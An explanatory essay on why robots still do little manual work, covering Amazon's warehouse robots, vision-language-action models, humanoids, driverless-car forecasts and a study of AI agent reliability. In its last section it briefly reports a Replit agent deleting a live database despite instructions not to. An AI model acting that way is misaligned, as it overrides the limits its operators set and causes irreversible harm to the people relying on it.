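A launch does not guarantee that a system will last. In October 2025, Amazon introduced Blue Jay, which coordinates several robotic arms at one workstation (Greenawalt, 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology*). Four months later, Amazon added a note to the announcement saying that it no longer used Blue Jay, although the underlying technology would continue to support employees.

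Packing machines can fold a box, cut it to size, seal it and print the label. A person usually puts the goods in, especially when an order contains several items of different shapes. Fragile goods are even harder to pack, because the packer has to judge how much padding they need and where to put it.

**Sorting.** Robots handle items much more easily once they are in a box or an envelope, since most parcels have a flat surface that a suction cup can grip. Robin, an arm that Amazon began testing in 2021, uses eight suction cups to lift parcels from a jumbled conveyor. Its engineers first tried simple rules, such as taking the largest parcel or the one on top. They then trained a model on past attempts so that it could predict which grasp was most likely to work. InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026) reports that this raised the success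 rate from 92.28% to 93.73%, which meant about 16,500 fewer failures over more than a million attempts. A fourth arm, Cardinal, stacks parcels of up to 50 pounds into carts.

**Truck loading.** Forklifts, some of them driverless, can quickly load goods already on pallets. People still stack most loose parcels by hand, fitting different sizes together so that the pile fills the trailer without collapsing. Unloading is easier to automate because the robot does not have to build a stable stack. Boston Dynamics sells a robot, Stretch, that unloads boxes from trailers.

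Amazon still has more than 1.5 million employees, though not all of them work in warehouses, and it plans to more than double its number of robot arms in 2026. Until arms can do more of the picking, its mobile robots may make the remaining human work faster and more repetitive. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, found higher injury rates at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its other warehouses between 2017 and 2020. Amazon calls such findings flawed and out of date, and says its rate of recorded incidents has fallen by 43% since 2019. Both sets of figures could be right, because Amazon's rate could fall over time even if injuries were more common at its robotic warehouses.

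Few warehouses are as automated as Amazon's. The logistics company DHL estimated in 2016 that 80% of warehouses had no supporting automation, 15% had equipment such as conveyors and sorters, and 5% were automated. The manual share is probably lower now, because robot sales have grown a great deal in the ten years since. Even in 2016, the share of goods that people moved entirely by hand was probably well below 80%, because the largest warehouses are the most likely to have robots.

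### Why people still do so much of the work

Better AI could directly increase what robots can do and make them cheaper to integrate. It would do less, at least at first, about low wages, old buildings and machines that still have years of use left. So how quickly an advance in AI could change factories and warehouses depends partly on how much of the gap each cause explains.

Robots most clearly lack the ability to do a job when the objects vary or bend. Vulcan has trouble with some items even though Amazon has spent years on the problem and has a strong incentive to solve it. Robots also struggle with wire harnesses, the branching bundles of cable that run through a car. Machines can cut, strip and crimp the wires, but people still do most of the layout because a loose cable has no fixed shape and the designs change often.

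Some countries use far more robots than others, and the robots' abilities cannot explain why, since any factory can buy much the same arms. South Korea has seven times as many robots per employee as the world average, partly because it makes a lot of cars and electronics, whose long production runs make integration worth paying for. Sales can also swing sharply from one year to the next while the technology barely changes. Popa reports that installations in China's food and drink industry rose by 86% in 2024 and fell by 37% in 2025. Such swings are more likely to come from investment plans than from changes in what robots can do.

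Low wages make every robot harder to justify, as the 30,000-hour payback at $10 an hour shows. They also help explain why people still assemble wire harnesses, which carmakers can have made in countries where labour is cheap. But China pays its factory workers much less than the United States does, and it still installed about nine times as many robots in 2025. Long production runs and cheaper domestic robots probably help, and Jane Heffner, the federation's president, credits a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago. China's ageing population may also make factory workers harder to find at any given wage.

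Integrating robots costs more in old buildings. Robots that carry shelves need smooth floors, wide enough routes and a suitable layout, and an owner who converts a working warehouse has to empty part of it first. A new building avoids most of this. Amazon's engineers developed the Hercules robot to a deadline because new European warehouses that needed it were already under construction. It is hard to tell how much of the gap between old and new warehouses these problems explain, because older warehouses also tend to be smaller, and a small warehouse has less work over which to spread the cost of automation.

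Even a much better robot would take years to replace the ones already in use. At the 2025 rate of installation, robot makers would need more than eight years to supply another 5 million. The federation expects annual installations to rise to 806,000 by 2029, which would shorten that time only somewhat. Many owners would also have little reason to hurry. Replacing a worker with a robot saves the worker's wages, but replacing an old robot with a new one brings only the improvement in running costs and output. An owner whose welding arm works well and has paid for itself may sensibly keep it until it wears out.

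## Robots that learn general skills, and humanoids

Much of the cost of a robot cell comes from planning every movement in advance and keeping anything unexpected away from the arm. Since 2023, several companies have tried to avoid this work by training one neural network to control many kinds of robot. If such a network can learn a new job from a few hours of examples, engineers will not have to start again for each job. That would weaken the premise that every field has to do its own work to get from demonstration to product. Makers of humanoids, robots shaped roughly like people, hope to go further and build a machine that can replace a worker without changes to the site.

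### Training a robot by example

A *vision-language-action model* is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. In *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, Lee (2026) traces the design to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Google started with a model already trained on text and images from the web. It gave the model a picture from a robot's camera and asked what the robot should do to complete a task, such as moving a Coke can to a photo of Taylor Swift. The model output a short string of numbers for the gripper's next position, angle and opening. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture, and the cycle began again. Moving the can to the photo could take dozens of cycles.

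The model learned which numbers to produce from human examples. Over 17 months, workers teleoperated 13 robots in three test kitchens and recorded more than 130,000 tasks, such as picking things up and opening drawers. The model learned how to move a can from these recordings. It learned to recognize Taylor Swift, who appeared in none of them, from the web, and it could combine the two skills.

Researchers call this *imitation learning*. At each moment in a recording, training adjusts the network so that it gives a higher probability to the movements the operator actually made:

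maximise the average of log P(operator's movements | images, joint positions, instruction)

A robot trained only this way can at best match its operators, who are often slow because they cannot feel what the gripper touches. Small errors also build up. If the arm drifts an inch from every path in the recordings, the model has no example of what to do there and may drift further.

Practice helps with both problems. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a method of reinforcement learning, which means learning from success and failure. The researchers work at Physical Intelligence, a company that former Google roboticists helped to found. They begin with a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, train it further on one task, and then have the robot attempt that task hundreds of times. People judge whether each attempt succeeded, and an operator sometimes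 takes over to correct a mistake. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until the task is finished, and the researchers use its predictions to score each stretch of movement:

advantage = predicted steps left before − predicted steps left after − steps taken

Suppose the network predicts 100 remaining steps and, ten steps later, predicts 80. The robot has made 20 steps' worth of progress in ten steps, so the advantage is 10. If the robot drops the cup instead and the prediction rises to 150, the advantage is −60.

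Movements that score above a threshold get the label "positive", and the rest get "negative". The main model then trains on all of them, including the failures, with the labels attached. When the robot is put to work, its instructions always include the positive label, so the model produces the kind of movement that scored well.

### Joining a slow planner to a fast controller

A robot arm may need a new command 50 times a second, which is too fast for a large model that reasons about a whole task. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among networks that run at different speeds.

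A planner turns the instruction "clean the kitchen" into a smaller one, such as "open the fridge door". An image generator then draws what the robot's cameras should see a few seconds later if all goes well. It draws new pictures whenever the small instruction changes or four seconds have passed. A network with 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) interprets these pictures along with the instruction and the live camera images. A smaller network, with 860 million parameters, uses the result to plan the next 50 movements, or about one second of motion.

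The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 movements before it switches to a newer plan. The planner and the image generator run separately, so the fast networks can use their latest output without waiting for new results. Ai and colleagues also simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds during training so that the robot would still move smoothly when the computing was slow. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics and Figure's Helix likewise combine high-level reasoning with fast low-level control.

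This arrangement works well for handling a shirt, which stays where it is, but less well for responding to sudden events. With 25 movements per plan and the longest delay, the arm could be acting on images about 0.7 seconds old, and a cup falls from a table to the floor in about 0.4 seconds.

### Success per attempt and hours of unattended work

Amin and colleagues tested their method on laundry, coffee and cardboard boxes. To make a double espresso, the robot had to grind and tamp the beans, lock the handle into a commercial machine and serve the cup, all within 200 seconds and without a serious mistake. It had ten minutes to fold, label and stack a box. In each of two rounds of box practice, robots made 600 attempts alone and 360 in which an operator intervened. The number of boxes completed per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second.

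Practice also more than doubled hourly output and roughly halved failure rates for making espresso and for the hardest laundry task, which included button-up shirts. Success rates reached about 90% or more on every task except that laundry task.

Those models had each specialised in one task. Ai and colleagues found that a single newer model could match them without extra training for particular tasks. In four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from its training data, it also followed sequences of three to six instructions far better than earlier models. Across the experiments, its success rate was often above 90% on familiar tasks, compared with 60% to 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot always tell which tasks were new, because the training data were so varied.

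One of the new pairings was folding a shirt with two heavy industrial arms that had never handled laundry in training. The model succeeded in 80% of attempts. Ten expert teleoperators, who were also folding shirts with those arms for the first time, succeeded in 80.6%.

The model could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply told to, but a person could talk it through the job with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then trained the planner on those instructions, and the robot did about as well without coaching. Nobody had to teleoperate the arms to teach it the task.

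These success rates do not show how long a robot can work without help. That also depends on how long each attempt takes and on what happens after a failure:

average time between calls for help = time per attempt / (failure rate × share of failures that need a person)

The table shows the result for a task that takes three minutes.

| Success per attempt | Time between calls if every failure needs a person | If one failure in ten does |
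|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| 99% | 5 hours | 50 hours |
| 99.9% | 50 hours | 500 hours |

Amin and colleagues ran the espresso robot for 13 hours straight, and another robot folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. A robot can run this long and still fail often. At 200 seconds a drink and a 10% failure rate, it would spoil about 23 espressos in 13 hours, which a café might accept, and it could carry on as long as it did not jam the machine. If every failure stopped the work, a robot doing a three-minute task would need to succeed about 99.93% of the time to have a 90% chance of finishing an eight-hour shift without help. Published success rates are well below that, so how well a robot recovers from its mistakes may matter as much as how often it makes them.

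### The data shortage

Language models learn from text people had already written for other reasons, but almost no recordings of robot movements existed until roboticists began making them. In 2025, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, put the difference at 100,000 years, about how long a person would need to read the text used to train a large language model. Someone who read 230 words a minute without stopping would read about 121 million words a year and need 99,000 years to read 12 trillion. Physical Intelligence's tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations amount to a few years.

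The comparison is loose, since an hour of reading and an hour of folding laundry may not teach a model equal amounts. Collecting that much data is also more feasible than it sounds. A hundred thousand years is 876 million hours, and paying teleoperators $20 an hour would cost about $17.5 billion, not much more than investors put into Waymo in February 2026. The robots would cost extra, and hiring that many operators would be a huge undertaking, but large AI companies could afford it if they were confident it would work.

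Simulated practice is much cheaper than practice on real robots, and a million simulated robots running at ordinary speed would accumulate 100,000 years of it in about five weeks. Simulators are good enough to teach robots to walk, but they are much less accurate about friction, cloth and the way objects shift in a grip, all of which matter for manipulation. More computing power does not help if a simulated towel doesn't behave like a real one.

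Video of people at work is plentiful and shows real towels. Ai and colleagues included video from wearable cameras, and their image generator had learned from web images and video. But video does not record how hard a person squeezes, and human hands move differently from grippers.

Robots can also collect data as they work. Ten thousand robots working 16 hours a day would need 15 years to gather 100,000 years of experience, and 100,000 robots would need a year and a half. Goldberg favours this route and argues that engineers should first use conventional methods to make robots useful enough for customers to buy. Parcel-sorting robots and Waymo's cars already gather data this way. His proposal is the strongest argument in robotics for making narrow systems reliable first, because those systems would produce the data that a general one needs.

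Physical Intelligence's results suggest that this order is helpful but not necessary. Its newer model learned partly from recordings of older models' attempts, including their failures, and did worse when trained without those recordings. Most of the attempts came from the company's own tests, so the robots did not have to be good enough to sell. Variety also mattered, since removing the most varied fifth of the robot data hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth.

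A general model may also need far less data for each new job. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes training the company's model on household tasks such as using a key and washing a greasy pan, with less than nine hours of data for most of them. The robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. A comparable model that had learned from the web but not from other robot tasks never succeeded. The company concludes that Moravec's paradox is about a lack of data, because people do not write down how to hold a sponge. These results support that view, since only the model with practice on other physical tasks succeeded.

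Customers can now do this training themselves. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service in which a company uploads demonstrations, trains a model, tests it on a robot and uses the failures to decide what to record next. One start-up used it to teach a robot to smooth the edges of small parts in four days. Another company's wheel loader fills trucks at a commercial site in Utah with nobody in the cab. Physical Intelligence sells the service and chose these examples, so they may not be typical. The models run in distant data centres, and some customers had trouble with their connections to them. Physical Intelligence still expects construction, surgery and warehouse automation each to need an entire company, which would leave a lot of work to be done field by field.

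### Brooks on touch and falling machines

Brooks thinks the humanoid companies are collecting the wrong kind of data. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025, he says it is "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to match manual workers at lower cost within decades. His argument starts with touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes a test at Umeå University in Sweden in which a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

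Figure and Tesla had said they would train their humanoids on video of people doing tasks, which leaves out touch. Supporters point out that neural networks mastered speech, images and text once engineers stopped hand-coding rules and gave them enough data. Brooks replies that engineers prepared the data carefully in all three cases. They divided sound into frequency bands, built networks that recognise a cat anywhere in a picture, and split text into common fragments of words. They could draw on long experience of recording and transmitting sound, pictures and writing, but nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back.

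He also doubts that robots are learning the right thing. Most systems learn to map sensor readings directly to the next movement, whereas he suspects that people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. The planner that Ai and colleagues added partly answers this objection, although it relies on images.

Brooks's last argument is about safety. Walking humanoids use powerful motors to keep their balance, and when one falls, its legs can swing with great force. A robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass, so its limbs carry about eight times the energy at the same speed. It also falls twice as far, so the fall releases about 16 times the energy. Videos of people standing beside small humanoids therefore don't show that full-sized ones are safe. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-sized walking robot.

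Brooks forecast in March 2025, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, that the dexterity of robots in use would "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", and he repeated the prediction in January 2026. He has a commercial interest, because his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment, but that doesn't weaken his arguments about touch.

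### What crude hands can do

People with little or no sense of touch in their hands can do more than the match test suggests. Some people who have lost an arm use a split hook, two rigid fingers worked by a cable, to farm, weld and do construction work. People with permanently numb fingers learn to guide their hands by sight. The woman in the Swedish test had no time to adapt to losing a sense she had relied on all her life.

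A reader of Brooks's essay mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who has a job. Brooks replied that she works as a law clerk and that her dexterity is far below what factory work requires. He added that without touch, nobody can reach into a bag and recognise an object they can't see. That is true, but a factory can often put the object where a camera can see it.

The robots that Amin and colleagues used made espresso and folded shirts with two-fingered grippers, relying on cameras and joint sensors with no touch sensors in their fingers. This shows that robots can do useful work with soft or awkward objects without a human sense of touch. It does not refute Brooks's narrower claim that a humanoid able to take over any manual job must be about as dexterous as a person. How much Brooks's claim matters depends on whether customers need a machine that can do every manual job or will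 buy one that can do only some of them.

In September 2025, Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, set 15 household challenges in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, which serve as a test of how fast robots' dexterity is improving. He explained that robots could already fold towels because the job needs little force, no sense of touch and a precision of only 1 to 3 centimetres. His challenges, which included turning a sock inside out, making a peanut butter sandwich and peeling an orange, were meant to need more than this. A robot had to work by itself, in an unedited video at normal speed, but could take up to ten times as long as Holson had taken to do the task himself.

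Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that Holson had thought home robots were 15 years away. Robots completed nearly all of his challenges within three months. Holson said in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* that this was about 15 months sooner than he had expected. The research institute IHMC Robotics won a medal for opening a door with a round knob in 18 seconds. Physical Intelligence completed the hardest task in three of the five categories and an easier one in the other two. Its robot's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and the robot could peel an orange only with a tool, which broke the rules. Both failures came from the gripper's shape, which is easier to change than a robot's sense of touch.

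A robot needed only one good video to win, so the medals don't show how reliably it can do the task. Physical Intelligence's average success rate of 52% is a better guide to reliability, and nobody would pay for a kitchen robot that failed half the time. Still, the speed of these results is evidence against forecasts that robots will need decades before they can even attempt such tasks.

Holson has since set a harder list of tasks. A robot must catch a thrown egg, hammer in a nail, put a fitted sheet on a bed and turn to page 67 of a paperback while holding it. Several of these require fast reactions, which would be difficult for a robot that plans half a second of movement at a time. He describes current robots as having "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer".

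### Humanoids at paid work

Humanoids still do very little paid work. *The Jobs Humanoid Robots Are Actually Taking in 2026* (Hale, 2026) says about 200 have real jobs, mostly moving plastic crates and loading parts. This is a blog's rough estimate, but other reporting also suggests that few are working. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that shipments quadrupled in 2026, but most of the machines were still in laboratories and showrooms in October. Factories had about 5 million conventional robots by then.

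| Robot | Place | Work | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agility's Digit | A warehouse run by the logistics company GXO | Moving plastic crates | Paid work |
| Robot.com's R-noid | About a dozen customers | Packing orders, loading food | Nearly 40 in commercial use |
| Figure's second model | BMW's factory in South Carolina | Loading sheet-metal parts | Ended in 2025 |
| Agile Robots' Agile One | Audi's test facility in Ingolstadt | Putting parts in order for assembly | Proof of concept |

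Brooks predicted that people would come to call machines with wheels and simple grippers "humanoids", and the R-noid, which has wheels instead of legs, suggests that this has begun. One at a golf course in New York loads food into delivery robots and helps staff pack orders, according to 智东西's *联手Physical Intelligence，美国配送机器人创企进军人形机器人* (2026). Robot.com expects its customers to save on labour eventually, but says its main aim for now is to make their employees' work more pleasant. Audi's robots take parts out of bins and arrange them in the order assembly workers need, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Audi teste des robots humanoïdes mobiles* (2026).

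Figure, which has given some of the most specific information about working hours, said in November 2025 that its robots had run for more than 1,250 hours at BMW over 11 months and loaded more than 90,000 parts. A full-time employee works more hours than that in a year. In August 2026, Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* reported that people still worked faster than the humanoids in car factories.

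The robots may have more trouble with small surprises than with speed. Jonathan Roberts, a professor of robotics at Queensland University of Technology, paid most attention to the work tasks at the 2026 Humanoid Robot Games, an international competition, where a cable at the wrong angle or a shifted package could be enough to cause problems. Roberts thinks the hardest part is for a robot to recognise that something has gone wrong and work out what to do next.

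The price of the robot's body is probably not the main obstacle. In October 2025, the company 1X offered a home humanoid for $20,000, less than the average price of a factory arm. It also planned to have staff remotely guide the robot through chores it had not learned, which would add labour costs beyond the purchase price. As with factory arms, a cheap robot may never pay for itself if it is slow and needs frequent help.

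Safety rules currently take away much of the advantage of a human shape. A commenter on Brooks's essay, writing as a member of Agility, said that safety standards for industrial robots still had to expand to cover humanoids, and that work on this was under way. Until then, a company can keep the robot separate from its employees, as it would a conventional arm, but it has to pay for barriers and floor space, and the humanoid can't take a worker's place on the line. The commenter called 24 months, or about September 2027, a conservative estimate for a humanoid safe enough to leave its enclosure in industrial settings, but Brooks doubted it would happen that soon.

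Manufacturers are preparing for far more robots than customers now use. The Chinese company UBTech opened a factory in Liuzhou in September 2026 with a target of more than 10,000 walking and wheeled robots a year, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026). Tesla has announced production of its own humanoid, Optimus, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has said the robot could bring in $30 trillion in revenue. These figures are targets and hopes, and a factory's capacity is weak evidence that its robots are useful. Repeat orders would be better evidence, because a customer that has run humanoids for a year knows how much help they need.

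## What slow progress in driving says about when general AI arrives

Driverless cars are the best test of the evidential reading, which treats slow progress in a narrow skill as a sign that general AI is far away. They have a much longer record than humanoid robots, and several people made dated predictions or bets about them. Humanoids have done too little paid work to test such forecasts.

Most adults can learn to drive. Companies have spent billions of dollars on automating driving, and by 2019 hundreds of thousands of Teslas were on the road collecting data, but progress still took far longer than the industry had promised. Of the twenty predictions by executives that Brooks charts, all eighteen for dates up to 2025 failed. If people with so much money and data were so wrong about one skill, forecasts that AI will soon master nearly every skill look reckless.

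### From driving to a date for AGI

In 2019, Brooks used driving to set an earliest date for general AI. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving car project, had just said that driverless cars would join the roads "over the next 30 to 50 years", or between 2049 and 2069. Brooks concluded that human-level AI would take at least as long because, as he told a reader, it was strictly a superset of driving.

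This reasoning would rule out the forecasts of the 37% of people surveyed at a 2018 conference who expected human-level AI within five to ten years. But Brooks also called a group of 18 experts wildly optimistic, even though their average forecast was 2099, thirty years after the end of Urmson's range. That criticism also depends on his belief that driving is "a very low bound" on general intelligence. He thought most of what people can do would be much harder for machines than driving and would come much later.

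Urmson's figure was also a doubtful basis for the calculation. Another reader found an interview in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years, followed by a phase-in over 30 to 50 years. On the most natural reading, Urmson was estimating how long driverless cars would take to spread, which depends partly on factories, prices and how long people keep their old cars. Brooks replied that the early services would work only in limited areas and would not be Level 5. He was right about that, but a phase-in can end decades after software is first able to drive anywhere.

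Later versions of the argument, such as Bouchard's in 2023, were based on the fact that no Level 5 car existed rather than on Urmson's date. Some sceptics have also made reliability part of their definition of AGI, so that if people do a task correctly 99.999% of the time, an AGI must do at least as well. Under that definition, rare failures on the road are direct evidence that AGI has not arrived, though they still don't show how far away it is.

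### Christiano's bets

The AI researcher Paul Christiano lost a series of bets on driverless cars and drew a much weaker conclusion. In early 2016, he bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. Almost everyone he spoke to disagreed, so he made about a dozen similar bets. He put the probability at 60% in April 2016 and below 50% by 2018. By the deadline, only Phoenix clearly qualified. Waymo and Cruise also gave rides in other cities, but with waiting lists or restrictions on where and when people could travel.

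Christiano later decided he should have said 30% to 40%. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field, and the three people he consulted who worked on self-driving cars had told him a 50% chance seemed crazy. But he thought 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%, because small differences in technology, regulation or luck could have moved the date by years.

The engineers he asked were pessimistic, and they were right, which suggests that the whole industry wasn't fooled by its own optimism. He attributed the optimism to company valuations, vague headlines and Elon Musk. Brooks's chart fits this account because it records promises by executives, who have investors and customers to impress. The failed promises are a good reason to discount what AI companies' leaders say about AGI, but a weaker reason to discount forecasts by researchers with less to sell.

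The gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" in driving had turned out much bigger than test scores suggested, and Christiano expected the same in other uses of machine learning. He also came to trust sceptics somewhat more. Even so, he put the chance of transformative AI by July 2033 at about 30%. He defined transformative AI as systems with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. The AGI researchers he most respected thought 30% was too low, though people working on driverless cars had thought the same figure too high for his original bet.

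At the same time, he made a new forecast about cars. His median estimate was that a member of the public would be able to hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities in about two and a half years, or about the end of January 2026.

On February 24, 2026, Waymo invited its first riders in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. It already served Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Miami, Atlanta and Austin, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *San Antonio riders can now hail self-driving Waymo robotaxis*, so the launch brought its total to ten metropolitan areas. Waymo then served ten of the 50 largest US cities, because Orlando ranks only 58th but the Bay Area service covers both San Francisco and San Jose. Not counting San Jose, it reached ten in April, when it invited its first riders in Nashville (Waymo, 2026).

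Christiano might have meant that anyone could hail a car without an invitation. If so, the date depends on when Waymo dropped its waiting lists, as it did in Houston in August and in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa in October.

| Who can ride | Does San Jose count separately? | Date of the tenth city | How late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited members of the public | Yes | February 24, 2026 | 1 month |
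| Invited members of the public | No | April 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| Anyone | Yes | August 20, 2026 | 7 months |
| Anyone | No | October 14, 2026 | 8 to 9 months |

Riders in Austin and Atlanta book through Uber and may get a human driver instead. Without those two cities and San Jose, the count on October 14 is still ten. Christiano's forecast was close by any of these counts.

Some of his bets had used a stricter standard, which requires the service to cover more than half of the commutes in each city. His median for meeting that standard was three and a half years, or about January 2027. Waymo will probably miss that date. Its first service area in Nashville covered about 60 of the city's 476 square miles. That area has since expanded, but Waymo's cars have been off the freeways in every city since November.

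He would have won his original bet in February 2026 if he had allowed ten years instead of about seven and a half. If a five-year forecast of AGI slipped in the same proportion, AGI would take almost seven years. One example can't establish a general rate of delay, but this one is better documented than most, and its delay is far too small to turn a forecast of years into one of many decades.

### Scoring Brooks's predictions

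Brooks published dozens of dated predictions on January 1, 2018 and has reviewed them every year since. Most are that something will not happen before a given year. In mid-2026, he settled several early in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* because he saw no chance of their failing.

| What Brooks predicted in 2018 | His date | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis with fixed stops in a major US city | Not before 2021 | Waymo opened in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020 |
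| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere within part of a major US city | Not before 2032 | Waymo offered this in San Francisco by the end of 2024, with remote help |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 largest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo served 14 cities |
| A robot that brings parcels from a van to inside the front door | Not before 2028 | Brooks knew of no plausible demonstration |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 | Brooks knew of no robot that did even one dependably |
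| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Large language models became widely accepted in 2023 |

His predictions about robots have held up well, and he now thinks some were too hopeful. He predicted that a laboratory robot able to find its way around almost any cluttered American home would appear no earlier than 2026, and he says nobody has shown one. His forecasts about humanoid hands run to 2036, so it is too early to score them.

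"No earlier than" predictions are easy to get right because they fail only if the event happens early. Someone who expected no progress would score well until something worked. Brooks also made a few harder predictions, that events would happen by a given date. For example, he predicted that a major city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and he now says that prediction is in "grave danger".

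Brooks's score on driving depends on his disputed rule that a car is not driverless if a person can help it remotely. Under this rule, no Waymo ride qualifies and his 2032 prediction has not been contradicted. Without it, he was too pessimistic by about eight years, as he acknowledges when he writes that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the one he had in mind. His 2021 prediction would also have failed by a few months if the Phoenix suburbs count as part of a major city.

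The rule makes sense as a test of what companies promised. In 2018 they described cars that would need no human help, and remote staff cost money. Brooks points out that his own company's warehouse robots work with no remote operators. But the evidential reading is about what software can do. Waymo's few remote assistants advise the cars and do not steer them, and a taxi driver who phones a dispatcher about a closed road is still driving. For this purpose, Waymo's cars should count as driving themselves almost all the time, within their limited areas.

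Brooks relaxed the rule for his 50-city prediction, though he still excludes services with a safety driver in a front seat. He assumed that Waymo would finish 2026 with ten cities and would then have to grow fivefold in a year to prove him wrong. Compton reported that Waymo already had 14 by September. It would still need more than three and a half times that many to reach 50 by the end of 2027, so Brooks will probably be right.

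He is less convincing as a guide to general AI. He expected a big development beyond deep learning from 2023 onwards, and guessed that its key paper had already appeared, but he says he had no idea it would be language models. Calling this prediction correct is also generous, because language models are themselves built from deep neural networks. None of his 2018 predictions about AI concerned proving theorems or writing software. His record is therefore good evidence of how slowly physical machines enter ordinary life, but little evidence of how soon AI will master work done on a computer.

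### Is driving a special case?

People who reject the inference from driving to AGI usually argue that driving differs from other work in an important way. One such argument is that driving was never an easy problem. Christiano argued in 2023 that quick perception and reaction are among the things evolution has made people best at, as in Moravec's paradox, so driving might be as hard for a machine as engineering or science, or harder. He did not think this was an after-the-fact excuse for the delays in driverless cars, because the view that science is hard and perception probably easy had gone out of fashion well before 2016.

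His suggestion has held up well since. Over the next three years, machines made enormous progress in mathematics and programming but still could not drive everywhere. Calling driving as a whole hard may be misleading, though, because a driverless car handles most minutes of driving easily. Brooks himself blamed the delay on "edge case performance".

Another difference is that most jobs let people check their work. Christiano compared drivers with software engineers, who can think carefully, run tests and fix mistakes before anyone uses the program. A driver has to make many quick judgements in a row and can take back few of them. Christiano thought it was a mistake to conclude from this one unusual job that the need for reliability would delay AI everywhere.

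This is the best of the replies because it explains why we should expect AI to automate work that is easy to check, such as mathematics, early and driving late. But Christiano's claim that most jobs are unlike driving is a judgement, since nobody has measured how much of the world's work is easy to check. Surgery, live negotiation and running a power grid all involve decisions that are hard to undo, and a report can contain an error that its reader can't quickly find.

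Cars also have to carry their own computers, whereas a chatbot can use a data centre. Tesla's driving chip has drawn about 36 watts, so over ten hours of driving it would use 0.36 kilowatt-hours, less than 1% of a 55 kilowatt-hour battery. At the same efficiency, ten times as much computing would use 6.5% of the battery, and a hundred times as much would use 65%.

Battery power would rule out a network a hundred times as large, but probably not one ten times as large, especially for a robotaxi that can recharge between rides. The price of chips and the need to react quickly limit the size further. Developers could find out how much these limits hold back driverless cars by letting a very large model drive in a realistic simulator with no limit on power. If it still mishandled closed lanes and floods, the size of the car's computer would explain little of the delay in driverless cars.

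The remaining difference is that a driverless taxi needs permits, unlike a program that writes proofs. Regulators have affected particular dates, such as Waymo's entry into San Diego, but they do not seem to have held back a car that was otherwise ready to go everywhere. Christiano thought in 2023 that better technology would have made deployment significantly faster under the existing rules. In November 2026, Waymo stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's ban did not apply. Looser rules would not have stopped its cars from driving into construction zones.

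### Software agents that nobody watches

Supporters of the inference can answer that general AI needs reliability too. An AI that does a whole job remotely has to work for hours or days while nobody checks each step. Some software agents (AI systems that take actions such as editing files or issuing refunds) have failed badly at this. One made by Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

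Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured how far agents have improved. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. The 165 tasks from GAIA involve browsing the web and handling files. The 26 tasks from τ-bench simulate airline customer service, and the researchers left out another 24 that had known errors.

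Each model attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made the agents' tools fail at random with a probability of 20%. Finally, they asked each agent how confident it was in its work. Their measure of whether repeated attempts end the same way is

consistency = (2p − 1)²

where *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. One that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36. At that rate, it would have about a one in three chance of getting through five attempts without a failure.

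Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on GAIA. The agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. Newer models were better at estimating how often they would succeed. On GAIA, however, they were no better at identifying which answers were wrong, which people need to know to decide what to check.

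The small improvement is compatible with unattended agents failing much less often than they did in 2024. An agent that fails a task every time scores 1 for consistency, the same as one that always succeeds. A newer model that succeeds at that task four times out of five scores only 0.36, even though it is far more useful. Rabanser and colleagues separate reliability from accuracy because they want to know whether people can predict what an agent will do, but someone deciding whether to leave an agent alone needs both figures. Two benchmarks are also a small sample of remote work, and the researchers ran each with only one way of connecting the model to its tools.

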